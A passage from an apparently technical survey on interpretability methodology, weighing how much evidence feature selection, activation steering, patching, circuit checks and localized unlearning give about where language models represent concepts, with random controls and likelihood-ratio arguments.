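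One experiment compared the ordinary top 100 features with sets made up of the top 50 and another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. In 32 draws on Gemma-2-2B, some of the partly random sets steered better than the top 100. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it sounds, because chance alone would put many of the draws ahead if the features in this range were all about equally useful.

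In a separate test on making text less toxic, steering with the usual top-ranked features succeeded 66% to 70% of the time, depending on the selector. Replacing some of those features with random ones from a larger pool lowered success by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points, and using ten times as many features lowered it by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The ranking is therefore somewhat useful, but a considerably worse set of features lowers success by only a few points.

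Liu and colleagues replaced some of the selected features with others that point in similar directions to the highest-ranked ones. They reason that an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, some of which receive low scores even though they would steer equally well. The replacement raised success by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the same test and sometimes by more in other tests, with a gain of up to 4.5 points for one selector on Llama-2-7B.

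The highest-ranked features in these rankings often seem unrelated to the task. For the toxicity task, one selector's top three features had descriptions about creativity in art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results. Features for anger and vulgar language ranked fourth and fifth. Yet steering with that selector's features raised success from 63% to 74% in the main experiments.

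On some tasks, selecting features made little difference. When Gemma-2-2B had to resolve conflicts between a prompt and what it had learned, steering with a plain activation-difference vector, without an SAE, succeeded 60.3% of the time, compared with 58.5% to 59.8% for the four feature selectors. On the same task with Llama-2-7B, however, all four selectors did better than the plain vector by about 5 to 6 points.

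### Lowering one answer and producing another

Many changes can stop a model from giving an answer, including damage so severe that it writes nonsense, but only a narrow set makes it give a specific different answer. The choice of selector should therefore matter less when steering to suppress a behavior than when steering to produce one.

The refusal experiments include a small example of this difference. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features could not raise the refusal rate by 10 points at any strength up to 20. When Khan and colleagues steered the same features in the opposite direction at a strength of 20, refusals dropped substantially. Part of this drop may come from damage to the output, since strong steering often makes the text repetitive. A test of suppression can therefore make almost any selector look successful unless it also checks the quality of the text.

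Producing a chosen answer is a stricter test. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B and features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE and breaks the MLPs' computations into features. An attribution graph estimates how much these features influence one another and the output. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had 1,182 features.

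They ran these features on a few variations of the prompt and grouped those that responded to the same concept, such as Texas, or that were active just before the same word, such as Austin. To redirect the model from one state's capital to another's, they ablated the groups for the original state and amplified those for the new one. They counted a swap as successful if the continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

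Each swap had a layer-matched random control that used features from outside every task-related group. The table shows how often each kind of swap succeeded.

| Task | Swaps | Grouped features | Layer-matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
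| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo searched for the best strength for each swap and kept the best of seven combinations of groups, so the success rates are higher than a single attempt would give. They also searched for the best strength for the random features and kept the best of three draws. The difference in success rates is far too large for the extra attempts to explain.

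Selecting features by their influence in the graph also worked poorly. The most influential features, chosen until their total influence matched that of the grouped features, changed the capital in only 4.2% of swaps. This is probably because many influential features do the same job for every state, such as representing that the answer is a capital. They contribute heavily to the original answer but don't distinguish Austin from Sacramento.

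Once the features relate to the right concepts, the exact selection matters much less. In a smaller test with Austin as the new answer, automatically formed groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and groups labeled by a person succeeded for 38, while the random features failed for all 49. The person marked 21 features in the Dallas graph, while the automatic method grouped 458.

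## Evidence from editing random locations: what a successful intervention proves

In many interpretability studies, researchers score the parts of a model, edit the highest-scoring ones and see the expected change in behavior. They then conclude that the scores correctly show where the model carries that behavior. Wang and Veitch cite 17 works that roughly fit this pattern, including the studies by Meng and colleagues on facts and by Li and colleagues on truthfulness.

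The argument uses a control claim to support a localization claim. This works only if the edit would probably have failed had the scores been wrong. Bayes' rule makes the requirement exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

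The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If edits work 90% of the time at the right location and 90% of the time at wrong ones, the ratio is 1, and a successful edit is no evidence that the location is right. Estimating the denominator requires edits at other locations, so someone who edits only the selected parts cannot know it.

### Random heads under two kinds of edit

Wang and Veitch made those edits for Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, again using Alpaca and selecting 16 heads with probes. The test questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Judge models rated each answer for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two averages.

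They began with standard steering, as in the original study. For comparison, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed steering vectors for them in the same way and tried a range of strengths. The probe-selected heads scored much higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect. The p-value must rest on further assumptions, because ranking one selected set against 16 random ones cannot give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06. Still, this looks like good evidence that the probes found special heads.

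Wang and Veitch saw a flaw in the comparison, which uses the same activations to select heads with probes and to compute the steering vectors. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, its steering vector is mostly noise, so steering there will fail even if a better vector would have worked.

They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. For a question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful one $y^-$, the training minimizes

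$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the edited model, $\pi_0$ the original and $\tau$ sets how far the truthful answer should gain on the untruthful one. (The paper prints a maximization, which would drive the model away from this target.) In each layer, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

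to the residual stream. Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream, and $b_h$ is a trained vector that plays the part of the steering vector. The vector $o$ holds the outputs of all heads in the layer, and the trained vector $a$ turns them into a strength for each token.

Wang and Veitch also trained an edit with no restriction on the heads, to estimate the best achievable result. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, although it changes only the matrices $W_h$. The unrestricted edit did far better than standard steering. The optimized edit at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted one, but optimized edits at the random heads that had barely responded to standard steering often did just as well. Without that comparison, the result at the probe-selected heads would seem to be excellent evidence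 for localization.

Editing sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to succeed regardless of which heads are chosen. Wang and Veitch therefore drew 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit at each one. The edits at five of these heads matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

The result for single heads goes a long way towards explaining the result for sets of 16. If 5 in 24 heads are each sufficient, the chance that a random set of 16 contains at least one of them is

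$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98.$$

However, the edit at a single head is only partly local, because its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Of the 4,096 numbers that $a$ can depend on, the chosen head supplies only 128. Information about truth in a neighboring head could therefore control how strong the edit is. Wang and Veitch note that a constant strength would also be possible, and it would be a stricter test of what one head can do.

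The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions even with optimized edits. These questions are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not by judging what it writes. The heads may therefore have some special connection to the probabilities the model assigns to true statements, though Wang and Veitch don't consider the difference rigorous evidence of that.

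### How much one success changes the odds

Suppose that a selector picks one head and an optimized edit there matches the unrestricted edit. Let "right" mean that the unedited model carries truthfulness in that head. If a wrong head succeeds 5 times in 24 and the right head always succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1}{5/24} = 4.8.$$

The success can multiply the odds by no more than this, because the right head cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. Someone who gave the head a 50% chance of being right should now give it at most 83%, and someone who gave it 10% should now give it at most 35%. If the head were no better than a random pick from 1,024 heads, one of which was right, the probability would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. For a set of 16 heads, where random sets succeed 98% of the time, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.02.

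These figures assume that all 24 random heads are wrong. If some of the five successes came from heads that do carry truthfulness, wrong heads succeed less often and the ratio is higher. The figures also assume that a wrong head picked by the selector is as easy to steer as a random one. Probes might tend to select heads in layers where almost any edit works, which would lower the ratio. Because the sample is only 24 heads, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 42%, so the maximum ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 14.

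Wang and Veitch conclude that edits alone cannot provide evidence for localization. Their experiment supports this when successes are reported without a control, but other interventions can succeed far more often at selected locations than at random ones. When Birardi and Paulo swapped state capitals, for example, the grouped features succeeded about 100 times as often as random features from the same layers. This is strong evidence that the selected features were better than random ones, but weaker evidence against the possibility that they were related to the answer without being the ones the model normally uses.

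### The case for the weaker edit

An optimized edit, like a ROME edit, can create a behavior at a location that previously had no role in it, because training can use any change that produces the behavior. Standard steering is more constrained because its vector comes from a difference already present in the head's activations. Steering's failure at random heads may therefore be stronger evidence about localization than the success of optimized edits there.

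A less effective edit can be a better test if its likelihood ratio is higher. Suppose standard steering works at 60% of right locations and 5% of wrong ones. A success then multiplies the odds that the location is right by 12, compared with at most 4.8 for the optimized edit. However, the noisy vectors that worried Wang and Veitch could account for much of such a difference between right and wrong locations. A fairer comparison would use random heads with equally reliable steering vectors, such as heads where two halves of the data give nearly the same vector.

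Optimized edits are better suited to ruling a location out. If even the best available edit at a head cannot make the model more truthful, the head is unlikely to be where the model carries truthfulness. Suppose optimized edits fail at 5% of right heads and, as in the experiment, at 19 of 24 wrong ones. A failure would then divide the odds that a head is right by about 16.

### A patch that opens an unused path

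Optimization can mislead even when it only chooses which natural values to copy. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy an activation's value along a single direction and leave the rest alone. Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is connected but always zero. Suppose we patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along the direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding it to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output as an input of 5 gives, even though the patch doesn't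 change $h_3$. The patch uses the difference in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which then affects the output through a connection the network otherwise never uses.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, where the model has to keep track of which of two names came first. They searched automatically for a direction that would reverse this information, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the other name.

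| What the patch copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part in the MLP is the part that the output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read.

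Copying the whole MLP activation did not reverse the preference, so this MLP does not seem to pass on the order of the names in ordinary use. Yet the search found a direction inside it with a considerable effect, though most of that effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. The search found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, passed the same checks.

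These results suggest why edits to facts can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along one direction of an MLP's activations. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, all the success scores fell below 0.001. A ROME edit may therefore also activate a normally unused path in a layer that did not store the fact.

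Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. Their example is $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction that carries the signal in the small network. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

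The example depends on the length of the vector. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and stretching $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length brings the output to exactly 5. Wu and colleagues expect the stretching to increase the loss, but it removes it. The test still fails, because the misleading direction now also gives 5. Without the stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. So neither version of the test identifies the direction that carries the signal in this small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this network, since a change of coordinates swaps their roles.

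The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference for its answer by 46.7% but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the preference without changing any answers. But the average preference on this task is about 3.5 logits, so the reduction is a substantial shift of roughly 1.6. Several components usually contribute to an answer, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three with an effect this large would reliably reverse it.

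Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may show only that a search can fit one example. If a search can fit one example at any layer, its success gives almost no evidence about which layer carries the information.

### Better accuracy from irrelevant cues

The same problem arises when attribution scores guide training. Models that answer questions about images often rely on the wording of the question. To correct this, two methods, HINT and SCR, use a gradient score that measures how sensitive the answer is to each region of the image. They train the model to have high scores for the regions that people consider relevant. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points on VQA-CPv2, a test whose common answers differ from those in the training data. This seemed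 to show that the models had learned to use the relevant regions.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with deliberately wrong regions. The baseline model's accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions the training favored | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
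| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn for each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

In this experiment the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The gain seems to come from disrupting what the model had learned about common answers, because accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% with a penalty that used no image regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training data.

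The correct cues improved the model's attributions slightly, but its accuracy did not improve with them. With HINT, 30% of the correct answers depended most on a region that people rated among the three most relevant, compared with 20% for SCR. Both figures were lower with the wrong cues.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such comparisons hide the benefit of correct cues, because many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them. In GQA, another dataset of this kind, a common way of matching regions to objects marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marks 2.6. Poor labels like these would make relevant cues look more like irrelevant ones, but they cannot explain why random cues raised accuracy by 8 points.

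### Steering a letter instead of a meaning

Even when the edit and the location stay the same, a success can have more than one explanation. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered four models that had to label behavior in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They computed the steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector that steers a model towards "expected" could therefore be steering it towards the idea or towards the letter C.

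To test whether the vectors represented the idea or the letter, they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", a vector for the idea should favor A, while a vector for the letter should still favor C. Before the change, steering raised the target's log-probability relative to its alternative by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, it still raised the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, but it shifted the labels by −0.97 to 2.18, so it sometimes worked against the intended meaning. Steering heads selected with probes produced the same pattern in the three models where steering had worked.

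A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, in directions that favor one option's logit over another's, kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters. However, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter when the researchers also varied the symbols and the order of the options. On a different dataset, which asks whether an action is bad, OK or good, the models taken together followed the meaning under all five reassignments.

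Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on questions with free-form answers. A vector for refusal produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no more refusals in free text. A vector for sycophancy did the reverse. Wang and Veitch judged free-form answers in their main test, so a preference for a particular answer letter cannot explain their results.

### Whether later computation uses the edited value

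A more demanding test checks whether the model later computes with the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down each state as it went. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed this bit inside the model by editing a 16-dimensional part of the activation, and left the written text alone.

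If the model uses the edited bit, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to the new value. This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same size. Changing the next move also changed the result according to the rules. These results are much more likely if the model uses the bit than if the edit only pushed it towards a particular answer, because such a push would not make the result change with the next move.

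Ordinary steering looked different when Shih and colleagues studied function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads chosen for their causal effect on a task. One vector made Qwen change verbs from present to past tense, and another made Llama translate English into Spanish. The researchers measured each vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying the activations from a correct prompt at the steering layer and all later layers.

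| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from a correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector at the natural size of the change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts, so the steering did not work by restoring a value the model normally has at that point. In Llama, other directions of the same length had little or no useful effect, so the effect was at least specific to that vector. But in Qwen, three vectors from related sources reached 61% to 67%, more than the intended one.

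The experiment covers one layer and one token position per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The natural representation of the task could lie at other positions or be spread over several layers. Steering can also work with different vectors and still depend on a particular circuit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that quite different vectors for refusal acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90%, while random circuits twice the size carried less than 10% of the effect.

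### Testing a subnetwork against the worst case

A proposed circuit can also pass the usual check, which ablates everything outside it, for the wrong reason. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use, and then applied a stricter version of this check.

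On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning with the usual check left 14 pieces that still predicted the bracket. A stricter check uses an optimizer to partly restore the discarded pieces in whatever combination does the most damage. Restoring them should be harmless if they don't matter, but the 14-piece circuit failed completely. Pruning with the stricter check kept 158 pieces.

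Comparison with the full model shows which circuit is more accurate. Removing the selected output pieces of the layer 1 attention from the full model cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. The same removal in the larger circuit cut it to 0.021 under the stricter check. Under the usual check, the probability stayed near 1, as if these pieces were unnecessary. An optimizer can create combinations that never occur naturally, so failing the stricter check doesn't always mean that a circuit is incomplete. Here, however, the removal experiment supports the stricter result.

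In the same study, Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of the model that becomes active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The fact that such an edit can work supports the claim that the piece detects emoticons. It isn't evidence of where the model had represented surprise, because the researchers added the surprised face themselves.

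### What would make the inference stronger

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. An associational claim is that an activation predicts a behavior. An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes the behavior on average over some prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on a particular prompt if the activation had been different. On this view, successful steering shows that a vector can be used to control the model, but showing that the model represents a concept such as honesty along that vector requires further evidence.

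In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which many authors use loosely. They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, since backup heads may respond to the change.

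Each addition to the usual argument should make success less likely at a wrong location. Random controls are the most direct addition, provided they match the selected parts in number and layer and get the same optimization and tuning. Eswar and colleagues matched the layers in their refusal experiment but did not tune the controls. Showing a large likelihood ratio also takes many controls. To be 95% confident that edits at wrong locations succeed less than 5% of the time, a researcher needs 59 random edits without a single success. Even then, the ratio is known to be above 20 only if edits at the right location always succeed.

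Varying the strength of an edit helps distinguish a signal the model uses from one the edit creates. If a head carries truthfulness in ordinary use, edits within its natural range should already have some effect, and larger edits should have larger effects. An effect that appears only at dozens of times the natural size, as with the function vectors, suggests another explanation. Finding no effect at natural size is weaker evidence, because redundant parts of the model may compensate for a small change.

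Testing whether an edit's effects are specific can raise the ratio considerably. Suppose that only one of the five successful random heads also left the model's arithmetic and general knowledge intact. If the right head would also pass this test, the maximum ratio would rise from 4.8 to 24. Other useful checks include reassigning the answer letters, paraphrasing the prompts and trying other vectors of the same length. Repeating the same edit on similar prompts adds much less evidence, because an edit that succeeds at a wrong location will probably succeed there again.

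Fixing predictions in advance limits the number of ways to succeed. If a wrong location has an independent 5% chance of success at each of ten strengths, it will succeed at least once 40% of the time. Reporting only the best strength would then lower the maximum ratio from 20 to 2.5. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their study of sign errors, which is still unusual in this field.

Removing the 16 probe-selected heads from the unsteered model would test whether they are necessary for its truthful answers, as long as the experiment also checks whether other components compensate for the loss. A different experiment would hold those heads at their normal values while an optimized edit acts on random ones. In Wang and Veitch's experiments, the probe-selected heads were free to respond, so an edit to an early random head could have worked by changing their inputs. If the random edits failed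 when the probe-selected heads were held fixed, that would show that those heads do matter.

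## Evidence from unlearning: does targeting the right weights make removal last?

In an ordinary model, we can't directly check whether an attribution found the weights that store a fact, because nobody chose where to store it. Researchers can avoid this problem in unlearning experiments by teaching a model invented facts while letting only certain weights change. They then try to remove the facts by changing either those weights or others. This tests the main promise of localized unlearning, that changing the weights that store a fact removes it permanently.

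### Why one attribution method cannot grade another

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to run a trusted attribution method on an ordinary model and treat its top-ranked weights as the true location of a fact. A second method that picked other weights would score poorly, but the score would measure only agreement between the two methods, and both could be wrong. If LRP had been used as the ground truth in the refusal experiments of Eswar and colleagues, integrated gradients would have looked about 90% wrong, although its edits worked too.

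Planting the knowledge avoids the circularity, because the researchers choose its location before any attribution method runs. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) injected new information into a small subset of weights and checked whether localization methods could find those weights. But they did not use the planted weights to test unlearning, which leaves open whether finding the right weights makes removal any better.

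### Unlearning at the planted weights and elsewhere

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues first tested selectors that other researchers had proposed for unlearning. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on TOFU, 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then tried to remove a tenth of the answers while keeping the rest. Each selector ranked the models' value vectors, the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and unlearning changed only the top 10%.

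The selector called Activations multiplies a vector's length by its neuron's activation. MemFlex selects vectors with large gradients that point in different directions for the facts to forget and the facts to keep. WAGLE multiplies each weight by its gradient, much as gradient attribution does, and penalizes interference with the facts to keep.

Stronger unlearning usually damages more of what the model should keep, so a comparison at one arbitrary strength can mislead. Lee and colleagues measured memory by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. They blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve. At the point where the model had lost 5% of its general utility, they also measured TOFU's forget quality, which compares the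 model with one that never saw the facts. Higher is better for both the area and forget quality.

| Vectors changed | Area, LLaMA | Forget quality, LLaMA | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

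Random vectors did best in every column, though two of the LLaMA areas are too close to those for random vectors to count as worse. The learning rates may explain why. Lee and colleagues adjusted them until forgetting was almost complete, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high as the one for vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE. The selected vectors therefore seem to have strongly affected the model's output, probably including the answers it was supposed to keep.

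In further tests on LLaMA, WAGLE did slightly better than random selection on the area measure when it chose 5% of the vectors or when the unlearning method changed, but it still did worse on forget quality. In its original form, which ranks individual weights and updates the top 80%, it did worse on both measures. That last test is weak evidence about location, because any two selections of 80% share at least three-quarters of their weights.

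These selectors might have failed only because they missed the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained each model on the facts to keep, chose 10% of the value vectors at random, and then trained only those vectors on the facts to forget. They ran the same unlearning methods on these vectors and, separately, on an equally large random set that excluded them. WGA directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO treats them as negative examples, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations. The table gives the areas, averaged over five random seeds.

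| Unlearning method | LLaMA, random | LLaMA, planted | OLMo, random | OLMo, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

With forget quality included, the planted vectors did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. Five seeds are too few to rule out an advantage of 0.02 or so in the area. They would probably have been enough to detect an advantage of 0.04 to 0.07, which is how far the existing selectors trailed random selection on OLMo. A repeat with NPO on invented personal records gave 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for random ones (p = 0.44).

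### How a change elsewhere can cancel a planted fact

Let $m_i(x)$ be the activation that scales value vector $i$ on input $x$. Suppose that planting a fact adds $\delta_i$ to each vector in the planted set $T$, and that unlearning adds $\eta_j$ to each vector in another set $R$. The two changes cancel on an input $x$ if

$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j(x)\,\eta_j = -\sum_{i \in T} m_i(x)\,\delta_i.$$

With many vectors in $R$, training can come close to this on all the prompts it uses. Lee and colleagues observed something similar when they trained each MLP's output to match that of a model never trained on the facts. Random vectors could reproduce the outputs about as well as the planted ones.

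However, the cancellation may not extend to other prompts. Suppose one planted vector has $\delta = 1$ and unlearning has changed another vector by $\eta = -1$. On the training prompts, both vectors' neurons have an activation of 1, so the net change is zero. On a prompt where the planted neuron's activation is still 1 but the other's is 0.2, the net change is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and most of the planted signal returns. Further training could have the same effect by shifting the second neuron's activation. Subtracting 1 from the planted vector itself would remove the signal on every prompt.

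Unlearning at the right location doesn't guarantee such a clean reversal, because most unlearning objectives depend only on outputs, and the planted vectors can also change in ways that only suppress the answer. Still, the example shows how location could matter for lasting removal even if it doesn't affect a test run right after unlearning. Lee and colleagues did not test after further training.

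### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test by planting personal data about invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights. With only 1% or 2% per group, the models memorized too little to be useful. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all the weights. Three groups formed the set to forget and the other three the set to keep, so the data to forget was planted in 15% of the available weights.

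Localization precision measures whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows a stronger sign of change than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. Each method's score is its best result across several signs of change, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the planting.

The researchers compared three practical methods with an oracle. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, edits MLP matrices in early and middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to select which modules to train, and SimNPO trains the model without localization. The oracle is given the weights that hold the data to forget and changes only those weights, lowering the probability of that data and raising the probability of the data to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses.

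| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct, 1B | Same, 7B | Change in MMLU, 1B (points) | Same, 7B | Precision, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.915 |

SimNPO was the strongest practical method on email addresses in the smaller model, but its precision was barely above chance. On the other three kinds of data in that model, MemFlex left no more tokens correct than SimNPO did. In the larger model, SimNPO's forgetting came with severe general damage, lowering MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points depending on the kind of data.

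The oracle can change only the planted weights, which largely explains its precision score of 0.915. The score would be 1 if all of them had changed. If unchanged weights count as ties, 0.915 means that about 17% of the planted weights did not change. MemFlex and AlphaEdit cannot raise their precision by picking the right modules, because the planted weights are scattered evenly through every matrix. Knowledge that a model learns in the ordinary way may be more concentrated, which would give such methods a better chance.

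To test whether the removal lasted, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on questions and answers about other people. They then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their data leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked heavily, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

Numerical data didn't follow this pattern. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite its near-chance precision. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, although its precision was 0.500. SimNPO and the oracle tended to leak the same people's data, so some items may be hard to remove whichever weights are changed. Boglioni and colleagues found much less leakage from the 7B model, but could not tell whether unlearning works better in the larger model or the attack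 was too weak for it.

### What a fair test of location would need

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of precision, because the oracle and SimNPO also differ in training objective, in how many weights they can change, and in how strongly they favor forgetting over retention. In the 1B model, SimNPO weighted forgetting 300 times as heavily as retention, compared with 5 times for the oracle. The researchers did not run the oracle's objective on a random mask of equal size or on all the weights.

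The oracle's mask also excludes every weight assigned to the people whose data the model should keep, which may explain why the oracle preserved that data so well. A random mask would include some of those weights, so a good control would need a second version that samples randomly only from weights that hold none of the data to keep.

Lee and colleagues applied the same objective to equally large sets of planted and random vectors, a control that LACUNA lacks, but they didn't test the model after further training. They planted knowledge in whole value vectors with a short round of fine-tuning, while Boglioni and colleagues planted it in scattered single weights by training on billions of tokens of mixed text. Both results can be right if many locations work equally well for suppressing an answer but targeting the planted weights makes the removal more likely to survive further training.

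An experiment to settle this would apply the same unlearning objective separately to the planted weights, to an equal number of random weights, and to all weights, then train all three models further and compare the leakage. If the model unlearned on random weights leaked no more than the one unlearned on planted weights, knowing the location would add nothing even for lasting removal. Even a clear advantage for the planted weights would not show how far the result applies to ordinary training, which can spread copies of a fact throughout a model.

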